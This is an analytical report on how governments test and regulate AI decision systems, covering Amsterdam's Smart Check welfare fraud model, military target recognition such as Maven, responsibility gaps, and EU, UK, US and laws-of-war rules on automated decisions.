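3. Check what the labels mean. Experienced staff should relabel some old cases without seeing the original result, and count how often they disagree with it.
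4. Test the system on cases from after the period it was trained on, and from places that supplied no training data.
5. Compare groups, counting both the people wrongly flagged and those wrongly missed.
6. Run the system beside existing practice without letting anyone act on its output. Investigators should then check some of the cases that neither the staff nor the system flagged, because otherwise nobody can count the misses.
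7. Release it in stages, starting with one office and with decisions that staff can easily reverse.
8. Before the first live stage, write down which results will stop the project and who has the power to stop it. Officials who choose the limit after spending the money will be tempted to choose one that the system has already met.

### What does a test with no errors prove?

Suppose a system makes no errors in 300 test cases. Its true error rate may still be above zero, because the sample may not have included the cases it gets wrong. If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test is the one at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

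(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a system makes no errors in a test, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives an approximate upper limit on its error rate, with 95 percent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A test of 300 cases without an error supports an error rate below 1 percent, and a test of 3,000 supports one below 0.1 percent. A single error among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6 percent. Even an error rate of 0.1 percent would mean 1,000 wrong decisions in a million.

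The rule also shows how little a test may reveal about a small group. If 30 of the 300 cases come from a minority, the test can show only that the error rate for that minority is below about 10 percent. Misses are hard to measure for the same reason. If 2 percent of claimants are fraudsters, a random sample of 3,000 claimants contains about 60 fraudsters, and a system that found all 60 could still be missing up to 5 percent of fraudsters.

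Neither 3,000 video frames of the same tank nor 3,000 claims handled by one careful office count as 3,000 independent cases. The limit also applies only to conditions like those of the test.

Showing that software is better than staff can take even more cases. If staff are wrong 10 percent of the time and the software 8 percent, an agency needs to test each on roughly 3,200 cases to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

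### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can send it to investigators, who may demand bank records or visit the person's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing an AI system, Smart Check, to do the first check in the caseworker's place. It wanted fewer investigations, and a larger share of them to find a real problem. The city also wanted to protect applicants, because people who receive too much have to pay it back, according to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025).

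The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as earlier benefits, assets and the number of registered addresses. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how each fact affected the score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators.

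The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data protection officer approved the project. The Participation Council, a committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, wanted it stopped. The council wrote in March 2022 that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

The city then ran the model on applications from the previous year. Staff investigated the flagged ones again, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes what this test found and gives results for the original model by nationality:

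| Measure | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6 percent | 53.0 percent |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7 percent | 17.7 percent |
| Share flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9 percent | 43.9 percent |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6 percent | 33.3 percent |

The model treated foreigners worse on the first three measures and Dutch citizens worse on the last, where a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The city chose to equalise the second measure because it thought each group should bear the same burden of needless investigations. It could not have equalised all the measures, since the two groups needed investigating at different rates.

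To correct the bias, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. They did the opposite for cases that had not deserved it. This removed most of the gap in wrongful flags by nationality, and the city's tests suggested that the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. But the correction widened a gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not looked for.

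The city also tested its own caseworkers, which few agencies do. They were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch citizens, while the original model had been more likely to wrongly flag men and foreigners.

### What happened when Smart Check went live

The pilot lasted about three months in mid-2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications, this time with real consequences. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. Bias also returned in the opposite direction. Lighthouse Reports found that women were 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and that Dutch applicants were wrongly flagged more often than others. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the project.

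The system probably flagged more people because more than half of its training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. If the true shares deserving investigation were 50 percent in the training cases and 7 percent in practice, a score of 0.56 would mean only about a 9 percent chance that an application deserved investigation, according to Elkan's correction for a changed base rate. The city could have fixed this by raising the cut-off.

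The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of the men and 12.2 percent of the women. A gap at least that large would appear about one time in six even if the model treated both sexes equally. Chance is a weaker explanation if wrongful flags were more common than in this example. The city had also admitted that judging which cases were "worth investigating" was partly subjective, so staff may have judged the pilot cases differently from the earlier ones.

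Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another 12 months of testing. That might have settled the question, but it would have exposed more applicants to a system that had so far produced no benefit.

### A failed project or a working safeguard?

Critics thought years of effort had been wasted. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The Pulitzer Center reports that Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, recalled discussing whether the money could have paid for staff to contact people in person. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

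The pilot could also count as a success for testing, because the city checked the model on past applications, limited the live trial and stopped when the results were bad. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

The second reading is more convincing, though the pilot had a serious flaw. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The Pulitzer Center says a person reviewed the same applications. Both could be true if that person saw the model's answer first. *Researchworthiness*, the Algorithm Register's official public entry for Smart Check, describes that order as the plan. Such a review does not show what staff would have decided on their own.

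Stopping the model did not make the process fair, because Amsterdam went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch citizens, the same groups the model had wrongly flagged more often in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". The city has promised a report on bias among its staff but has postponed it several times.

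Most of the argument about Smart Check concerned fairness, but the system would have failed even without bias, because it produced more investigations without finding problems at a higher rate. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that debates about AI ethics and regulation often assume that a system works as its makers promise, and go straight to whether its use is fair. It sorts failures into impossible tasks, faults in design or construction, breakdowns after release and false claims about what a product can do. An agency that followed this advice would check whether a system works before spending years making it fair.

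Whether a system works and whether it is fair are overlapping questions, since a system that works for most people but fails a minority has both a functional fault and a fairness problem. But Amsterdam could have dropped the model based on the number of investigations alone, without choosing among competing definitions of fairness.

### The target recogniser that was confidently wrong

Conditions in the Smart Check pilot differed from those in the system's training data, a problem called distribution shift. Distribution shift can have a much larger effect in military image recognition, where a change of camera angle may be enough to cause it.

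Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports on an experimental program that Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described in late 2021. At first, the program had to find one surface-to-surface missile, using data from a sensor that viewed the target at an angle. The Air Force then gave the program data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right perhaps 25 percent of the time, yet was "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

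The false confidence matters more than the low accuracy. An officer who relied on 1,000 results at 90 percent confidence would expect 100 mistakes, but at 25 percent accuracy there would be 750. Raising the minimum confidence score would not necessarily help, because a program calculates its confidence from patterns in its training data and may give equally high scores when those patterns no longer apply. The agency has to compare the scores with known answers from the new conditions.

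Simpson blamed the training data and did not think the Air Force should give up on the technology. More varied images would probably have helped, but they are hard to get for something like a Chinese missile launcher, which few people can photograph from every angle. Developers increasingly generate artificial images from real ones. The artificial images can fill in missing angles, but a test that also uses them may leave out whatever the developers did not think to include.

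### How accurate is Maven?

The published figures for Maven's image recognition vary widely, partly because they measure different things. A week after its first trials in late 2017, the software identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80 percent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. But *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, reports that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. For example, if software finds 80 of the 100 vehicles in a video and also marks 100 other objects as vehicles, it has found 80 percent of the vehicles, but 56 percent of its detections are wrong.

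Manson reported in 2024 that analysts in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified objects correctly about 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven. Maven's accuracy could fall below 30 percent in snow. The developers had trained it largely on images of deserts.

Jungle caused similar trouble. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, says that models with a 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan had only a 30 percent rate in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green forest instead of yellow ground. In Ukraine, the software had trouble with snow and with tanks whose turrets had been blown off. A test in Afghanistan could not have revealed these problems, however many cases it included.

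Developers can repair such failures if they get the right images. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes how the American team supporting Ukraine gathered more satellite images and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight. Training one algorithm could take 10,000 accurately labelled images. Developers also have to test a retrained algorithm all over again, because learning to recognise tanks in snow may have made it worse at something it previously did well.

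None of these figures describes the version in use in late 2026. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research organisation CSIS, says that by all accounts the Maven Smart System has improved dramatically since 2024, but gives no accuracy rate. It reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using the system matched the performance of a targeting cell that had employed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. This is good evidence that the system saves labour, but it does not show how often the targets were right.

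Some products may also have improved more than others. CSIS points out that Maven's target recognition is only one of the sources that feed the Maven Smart System. Manson found that efforts to put target recognition on drones had not succeeded, although the algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. Better satellite detection would not show that a drone could safely choose its own target.

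### What prevents proper testing?

Urgency is the most common excuse for skipping tests, and sometimes a good one. Togo could not wait for a perfect poverty register during a lockdown, and Ukraine could not wait for a year of winter trials. But governments can also choose to rush. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a permanent programme and pushed all branches of the armed forces to adopt it by September, according to Air Force Times. Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* blames targeting failures on the Air Force's obsession with speed, and describes an ambition to strike 1,000 targets an hour with AI. A commander held to such a goal has little reason to welcome a test that might slow the work.

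Secrecy keeps outsiders from checking the results. Kraus reports that Maven has been exempt from journalists' freedom-of-information requests for years and that its budget is classified. Publishing a target recogniser's exact weaknesses would help an enemy hide from it. That is a reason to share test results with legislators and an independent team with security clearance instead of the public, but not a reason to let only the developers see them. Amsterdam had a milder problem, because privacy law prevented it from releasing applicants' files. It ran Lighthouse Reports' tests on its own computers and released the totals. This took a lot of trust, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

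An agency may rely on a supplier's claims instead of testing a system, particularly when it has nobody able to question them. Bhardwaj argues that developers' greater expertise makes governments more dependent on the same firms when their products fail. An agency can reduce this dependence by keeping a set of test cases that the supplier never sees. A government's own claims can cause the same problem. Amsterdam's algorithm register lists Smart Check as out of use, but the city still claims there that the model can judge better than staff which applications need investigating. The entry was last changed in September 2025, nearly two years after the city stopped the pilot.

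Official purchasing rules may not require the right evidence. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) followed an invented AI project through the Pentagon's process for buying software. The core guidance supported ordinary software well, but it gave weak or no instructions on managing training data, deciding when to retrain a model or responding when its performance declines. Other documents filled some of the gaps, but each programme office had to work out what applied.

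The Pentagon has also lost many of the people who would do the testing. Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to check whether weapons work in realistic conditions, independently of the officials buying them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its staff cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous size. He said a review had found redundant work. The armed services run their own tests, so the cuts don't prove that any particular AI system went untested, but the services also want the systems they test. Checks after a system enters use have also been reduced. Air Force Times reports that US Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties shrank from ten people to one.

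### Testing without a right answer

For some decisions, even a well-funded test office has no answers to compare the system's with. One substitute is to invent a population whose answers the developers already know. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) does this for a model of how people think humanitarian aid should be shared out. Nowak generated 5.6 million artificial sessions from hidden preferences, and the model passed all 16 planned checks of whether it could recover those preferences, though Nowak concedes that two of the checks were weaker than their titles suggest. Nobody has yet trained the model on real data. A test like this can catch a program that fails to learn patterns known to be there, but it cannot show that real people resemble the invented ones.

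Armed forces can more easily test software that recognises physical objects. They can park real trucks, decoys and school buses on a test range, in snow and under camouflage, and count how many the software labels correctly. To test whether software like Lavender can recognise a militant from phone records, they would need a random sample of people, including some with low scores, whose true status investigators had established without using the score. They rarely have such a sample in a war, and an air strike may destroy the evidence of who the people it killed were. Without one, an army can't check whether the error rate is within the limit it was willing to tolerate, so it has no sound basis for letting the score decide whom to attack.

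## Who is held responsible for a wrong decision, and what does the law forbid?

When an inadequate system harms someone, it is often unclear who should be held responsible. A programmer wrote the software, a supplier sold it, a senior official bought it and a junior one clicked "approve". Each can plausibly claim that the mistake was someone else's. Some philosophers argue that with certain machines, none of these people might be responsible.

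### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), which starts from the ordinary principle that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behavior. The programmer of a conventional machine wrote its rules and can be expected to know them. A machine that keeps learning while in use changes its own rules, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do. Blaming either of them would then be unjust, and there is nobody else to blame. Matthias did not expect society to give up such machines.

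Robert Sparrow applied the argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007), using the example of an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. It is hard to blame the programmers, who may have warned the army about the aircraft's limits and cannot foresee what a learning machine will do. The commander sent the aircraft into battle, but the more autonomous it is, the less fair it is to blame the commander. Punishing the machine is pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow argued that a just war requires someone to be responsible for wrongful deaths, so using such weapons is unethical.

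The usual reply is that people who knowingly deploy an unreliable system are responsible for the risk they take. A commander may not be able to predict which targets a system will get wrong, but may still know roughly how many. If 10 percent of its targets are wrong and the errors are independent, 50 unchecked strikes have a 99.5 percent chance of including at least one mistake, so the commander can't call that mistake unforeseeable. Sparrow anticipated a version of this reply, in which an officer accepts the risk of a weapon going astray, as with long-range artillery, but thought it unfair to hold the officer responsible once the weapon chose its own targets.

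The reply is stronger than Sparrow allowed, at least for the systems governments have used. If a supplier or a superior gave the commander a false error rate, responsibility moves to whoever gave it. A gap in responsibility remains only when people tested a system honestly and it then failed in a way nobody had reason to expect. Robodebt and MiDAS do not fit this case, because they followed fixed rules and did not learn. Lavender is closer to the machine Matthias had in mind, but according to the officers, the military had measured its errors and used it anyway.

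### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist M. C. Elish argued that a human operator can similarly protect a machine and its makers by absorbing the blame for a failure that the operator had little power to prevent. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early accounts stressed the operators' errors, but a light in the control room had misled the operators by showing that a valve had received the signal to close, when the valve was stuck open.

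The officer who approves each target in 20 seconds is in a similar position, as is the caseworker with a few minutes for each flagged claim. The record only partly supports Elish's argument, which implies that such people are the ones who suffer when a scandal breaks. For comparison, the table includes two mistaken strikes that people decided on without targeting algorithms.

| Case | Who paid | Consequences for officials |
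|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | The Australian government | Two officials found corrupt but not prosecuted; 12 current and former officials found to have broken the public service code |
| MiDAS | The state of Michigan | Claimants sued several officials personally |
| Dutch childcare benefits | The Dutch government | The cabinet resigned, but its prime minister, Mark Rutte, returned to office after the next election |
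| Kunduz hospital strike, 2015 | The US government | 16 service members disciplined, none criminally charged |
| Kabul drone strike, 2021 | The US government offered payments | Nobody disciplined |

In the welfare cases, taxpayers paid. Junior staff did not take most of the blame, which reached senior officials late and mostly did them little lasting damage. Robodebt had removed most of the officers who might have absorbed the blame, so claimants bore the consequences instead. In the Kunduz case, those disciplined included a general. Elish's crumple zone idea is a good warning about how a ministry or company may defend itself, but these cases do not show that this defence usually works. The Minab school strike could still be an example if the unpublished inquiry blames only the analysts who handled the old target record.

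### Suing Michigan's officials and their suppliers

The *Cahoo* case over Michigan's MiDAS system tested whether claimants could hold particular people and companies liable. They sued under Section 1983, a federal law that lets people sue anyone who violates their constitutional rights while exercising a state's power. The defendants included agency officials and three companies: Fast Enterprises, which supplied the core of MiDAS; CSG Government Solutions, which helped manage the project; and SAS, which supplied fraud-detection software. Because the companies were private, the claimants also had to show that the companies had worked closely enough with the state to count as exercising its power.

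Qualified immunity protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that was clearly established at the time. In 2019 a federal appeals court refused to dismiss the due process claim against the Michigan officials on this ground. The right to notice and a hearing had been established decades before MiDAS, and using new software to take someone's benefits did not change that. The court assumed the claimants' allegations were true, as courts do at that stage, so it did not find that any official had broken the law.

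A claimant who gets past immunity still has to show what each defendant personally did. One official may have approved the fraud questionnaire, a contractor may have programmed it, and another official may have decided that a missing reply meant guilt. The political scientist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands". It describes MiDAS better than the responsibility gap does, because people took every step that caused the harm, even if no one person took them all.

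In the separate *Bauserman* case, the state paid the US$20 million that Michigan's claimants eventually shared. Suppliers can be liable to the government without owing anything to the people harmed. IBM, for instance, owed Indiana US$78 million for breaking its contract with the state, but that money did not compensate applicants who had wrongly lost their benefits.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue, but withdrew it in 2025. Wilson and colleagues report that citizens' groups had complained that claimants would still bear a heavy burden of proving that the AI caused their loss. The directive also excluded systems in which a person played a role, so an agency could have protected itself by adding a reviewer who changed none of the system's decisions.

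### When does a score count as a decision?

The same weakness affects Europe's main rule on automated decisions, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. The last exception matters most for governments, because a parliament can use it to authorise an automated benefits system.

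Wilson and colleagues point out that most AI systems probably fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, because a person is involved somewhere. They overstate what people then lose, since anyone can still ask an organisation for a copy of their data. But the GDPR's specific duty to explain the logic behind a decision applies to decisions covered by Article 22, so the number of people it protects depends heavily on what "solely" means.

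In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted "automated decision" more broadly in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit-rating company. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA would not fully explain the score and argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had no remedy, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated and SCHUFA would be exempt.

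The judgment concerned a private contract, but its reasoning also applies to welfare. If officials refuse nearly everyone with a score above 0.8, the score is in effect the decision, even if an official signs the letter. It is less clear whether a score that only selects people for investigation counts as a decision, because the investigation would also have to affect them significantly. The Dutch court that struck down SyRI thought a risk report did significantly affect people's private lives, though it was applying human rights law.

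The Court of Justice went further in February 2025, in the case of a customer in Austria refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. It held that people in this position are entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles used on their data. A complicated formula is not enough, but the company might show how far different data would have changed the result, which is roughly what people in Idaho needed when their care budgets fell.

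### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their use. Its "high-risk" list includes systems that public authorities use to "evaluate the eligibility of natural persons" for essential benefits and services, as Nowak quotes it, and systems they use to reduce or reclaim those benefits. A charity that uses the same software on its own cases is covered only if it acts for a public authority. There is an exemption for systems that do only minor or preparatory work, but not if they profile people, so most fraud-scoring systems would not qualify.

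Developers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, check the training data, keep records, make the systems accurate enough for their purpose and design them so that people can oversee them. Under Article 14, overseers should be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, reject the system's output and stop it. Agencies must give this job to people with the necessary training and authority, and must assess the likely effect on people's rights before using the system. Someone affected by a resulting decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. Unlike the protection in Article 22 of the GDPR, this right applies even when the decision was not solely automated.

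These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but earlier that year EU lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027 for benefit systems and most other listed uses. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems they already used comply. A ban on "social scoring" has applied since February 2025. It covers unjustified or disproportionate treatment based on people's behaviour or personal traits, and might prohibit the worst fraud scores in the meantime.

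The Act would not have stopped Robodebt even if it had applied in Australia. Its definition of AI covers systems that infer how to produce their output, and leaves out programs that only carry out rules written by people. An agency could therefore avoid the Act by replacing a machine-learning model with a crude formula, even if the formula made more mistakes. The GDPR, by contrast, covers any automated processing of personal data.

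The Act also does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It sets no conditions on an army that uses image recognition to find people to bomb, though it may set strict ones on a police force that uses similar software to find a suspect.

### Britain and the United States

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but loosened Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The old rule prohibited significant automated decisions unless an exception applied. Since February 2026, organisations may generally make such decisions if they tell the person, let the person respond and contest the result, and provide human review on request. Stricter rules still apply to decisions based on especially sensitive data, such as health records.

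The change moves the burden to the person affected, who has to realise that something is wrong and ask for a review. Robodebt showed that this works badly for people who don't open official letters. Under the new law, however, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", so a department can't avoid the law by having someone approve a list without reading it.

The US government has no general law like the GDPR. Its main civilian policy is memorandum M-25-21, in which the White House budget office told federal agencies in April 2025 to adopt AI faster, but set extra conditions for "high-impact" uses, where the output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. The conditions apply whether or not a person oversees the decision, which avoids the loophole created by the word "solely" in the GDPR. Agencies must test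 such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the staff who operate them and offer people a way to appeal. They had a year to comply, and were then supposed to stop using any system that fell short unless they granted it a waiver.

There is little evidence that agencies have complied with the memo. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) cites a federal inventory, updated ten days after the deadline, that lists 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them high-impact. Agencies have therefore taken the first step of finding and classifying their systems, but the totals do not show how many of the 445 passed a proper test. Agencies also do the classifying themselves, and they avoid extra work when they label a system low-impact. The memo does not bind the states, which run Medicaid and food aid, so it does not cover the software that Michigan and Nevada use to check SNAP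 cases.

Caputo would give courts more information by having agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" recording what each AI system is for, how they tested it and which version they used. If an update effectively changed the rules the system applies, the agency would need to go through a new public process, much as Arkansas should have done before it replaced its nurses' judgement with an algorithm. Judges would defer to an agency if it had audited its systems properly, rather than because of its general expertise.

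The dossier is the most useful of these ideas. It would record which version of a program produced a decision and could name the official who approved it, making the problem of many hands easier to solve. Deferring to audits is riskier. Robodebt might have passed an audit that checked only whether its code matched its specification, because the unlawful rule was in the specification.

American courts also expect an agency to give the true reasons for its decision rather than a plausible justification invented later, as Caputo noted in an earlier paper on delegation. A language model that refuses a claim and then explains why may fail this test, because nothing guarantees that the explanation describes the refusal's actual cause.

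### What the laws of war require

The laws of war do not mention AI, but they apply to any attack, however the attacker chose the target. The fullest statement of the rules on targeting is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, but its central targeting rules bind all states as customary law.

The rule of *distinction* allows attacks on fighters and military objects but not on civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Under the treaty, anyone whose civilian status is in doubt must be treated as a civilian. The treaty doesn't specify how much doubt is enough to trigger this rule, so the rule can't be converted into a minimum score for a program like Lavender. But a score based on whom someone phones is weak evidence of what they do, and officers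 who attack on that basis alone are ignoring a good deal of doubt.

The rule of *proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Attackers must judge this for each attack, so a fixed allowance of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for every junior militant would be hard to reconcile with the rule.

The rule on *precautions* requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. "Feasible" means practically possible at the time, so software can make the duty more demanding. A commander short of time had some excuse for not checking a thousand sites against recent images when that took months, but has much less excuse if a program can do it in an hour.

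States that have ratified the protocol must also carry out a *weapons review*. When they develop or acquire a new weapon, or a new "means or method of warfare", they must determine whether the law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States reviews its weapons under its own policy. It is less settled whether a review must cover software that only suggests targets. The phrase "means or method" is broad enough to include such software, and there is a strong practical case for reviewing it, because a lawful bomb can still be aimed using an unreliable list.

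Breaking these rules does not always make an individual a criminal. The statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians. An officer who honestly believed that a school was a naval building did not have that intention, and lawyers disagree about how far recklessness can substitute for it. This gap between the harm done and anyone's criminal guilt existed long before AI. A state remains responsible for its armed forces' unlawful acts even when no individual is guilty of a crime. In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed going further and making states pay for serious harm from autonomous weapons even when nobody intended it.

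### Why Directive 3000.09 mostly misses targeting software

The Pentagon has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. The current version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, aims partly to reduce the probability and consequences of failures. It requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before the military develops it and again before deployment, unless the weapon meets specific exemptions. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers behind the aircraft identification experiments, presented the 2023 update as a Pentagon official. He told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense (2023) reported.

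The extra review applies to autonomous weapons, which the directive defines as those that, once activated, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". A drone that searches an area and attacks whatever it recognises as a tank would qualify. Maven recommends targets and weapons, but an officer still has to approve the strike, and that approval counts as intervention even if it takes three seconds. The missile may be an ordinary guided one that cannot choose a target. So neither the software nor the missile triggers the directive's senior review, although using them together can lead to a strike based on an old database entry, with very little human thought.

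CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the directive should cover software as well as drones and munitions. The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it does, so a program that assigns targets and launches drones by itself should already count, but in practice people apply the definition to physical weapons. CSIS proposes saying explicitly that an autonomous weapon can be "running as the software that commands one".

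This would close one gap, but probably not the one that matters most today. The proposed definition still covers only systems that can act without further human intervention, so it would leave out a program if a person must click to approve each suggestion. CSIS also writes that the directive would then cover anything in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill". That would certainly include Maven, but it is much broader than the definition CSIS proposes. To cover targeting software as it is now used, the Pentagon could require a senior review whenever a program's recommendations determine most decisions in practice. Records of how often officers reject the recommendations would help show when this happens.

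On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, described the memo as ordering a sweeping revision of Biden-era limits on military AI. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would protect against the risks of a rushed update if it shortened testing or made it harder for commanders to exercise their own judgement.

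Just Security published a more modest proposal for the update, arguing that the directive needed tighter definitions rather than an overhaul because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". The 90 days ended on 3 September, but no revised directive appears to have been published by early December. The latest update listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* is from January 2023.

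The Pentagon is building an organisation to use these weapons on a large scale. At the end of September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it is supposed to start operating by 1 October 2027. According to the memo Vincent obtained, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation. It would be safer to settle the rules on testing before the command begins buying weapons.

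### What did the UN talks decide in November 2026?

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, the convention's 128 member states failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). They instead told a group of government experts to draft an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it would be legally binding.

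The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was weakened over the week. A clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening states were disputing all the key words. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and an hour and a half later "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions had been removed.

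Russia argued that existing law covers autonomous weapons, while the United States preferred voluntary rules. Their opponents replied that the laws of war were not written for automated targeting. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives Stop Killer Robots' count, which according to JURIST includes states that are only open to negotiating one. The Swiss chair of the conference defended the result as a "significant step forward", but the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The Red Cross has the better case, since either Russia or the United States can still block a binding text when the drafting ends.

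Even a strong treaty might not have covered the systems used in Gaza and Iran, because the UN's guidance defines autonomous weapons in much the same way as the Pentagon does, which leaves the same gap. After the conference, Nicole van Rooijen, who leads Stop Killer Robots, spoke of "AI in the targeting cycle", so at least some campaigners want to deal with both autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting.

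Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them outside the convention. Governments negotiated the bans on anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions this way, in talks that no single country could block. Neither Russia nor the United States has joined either ban.
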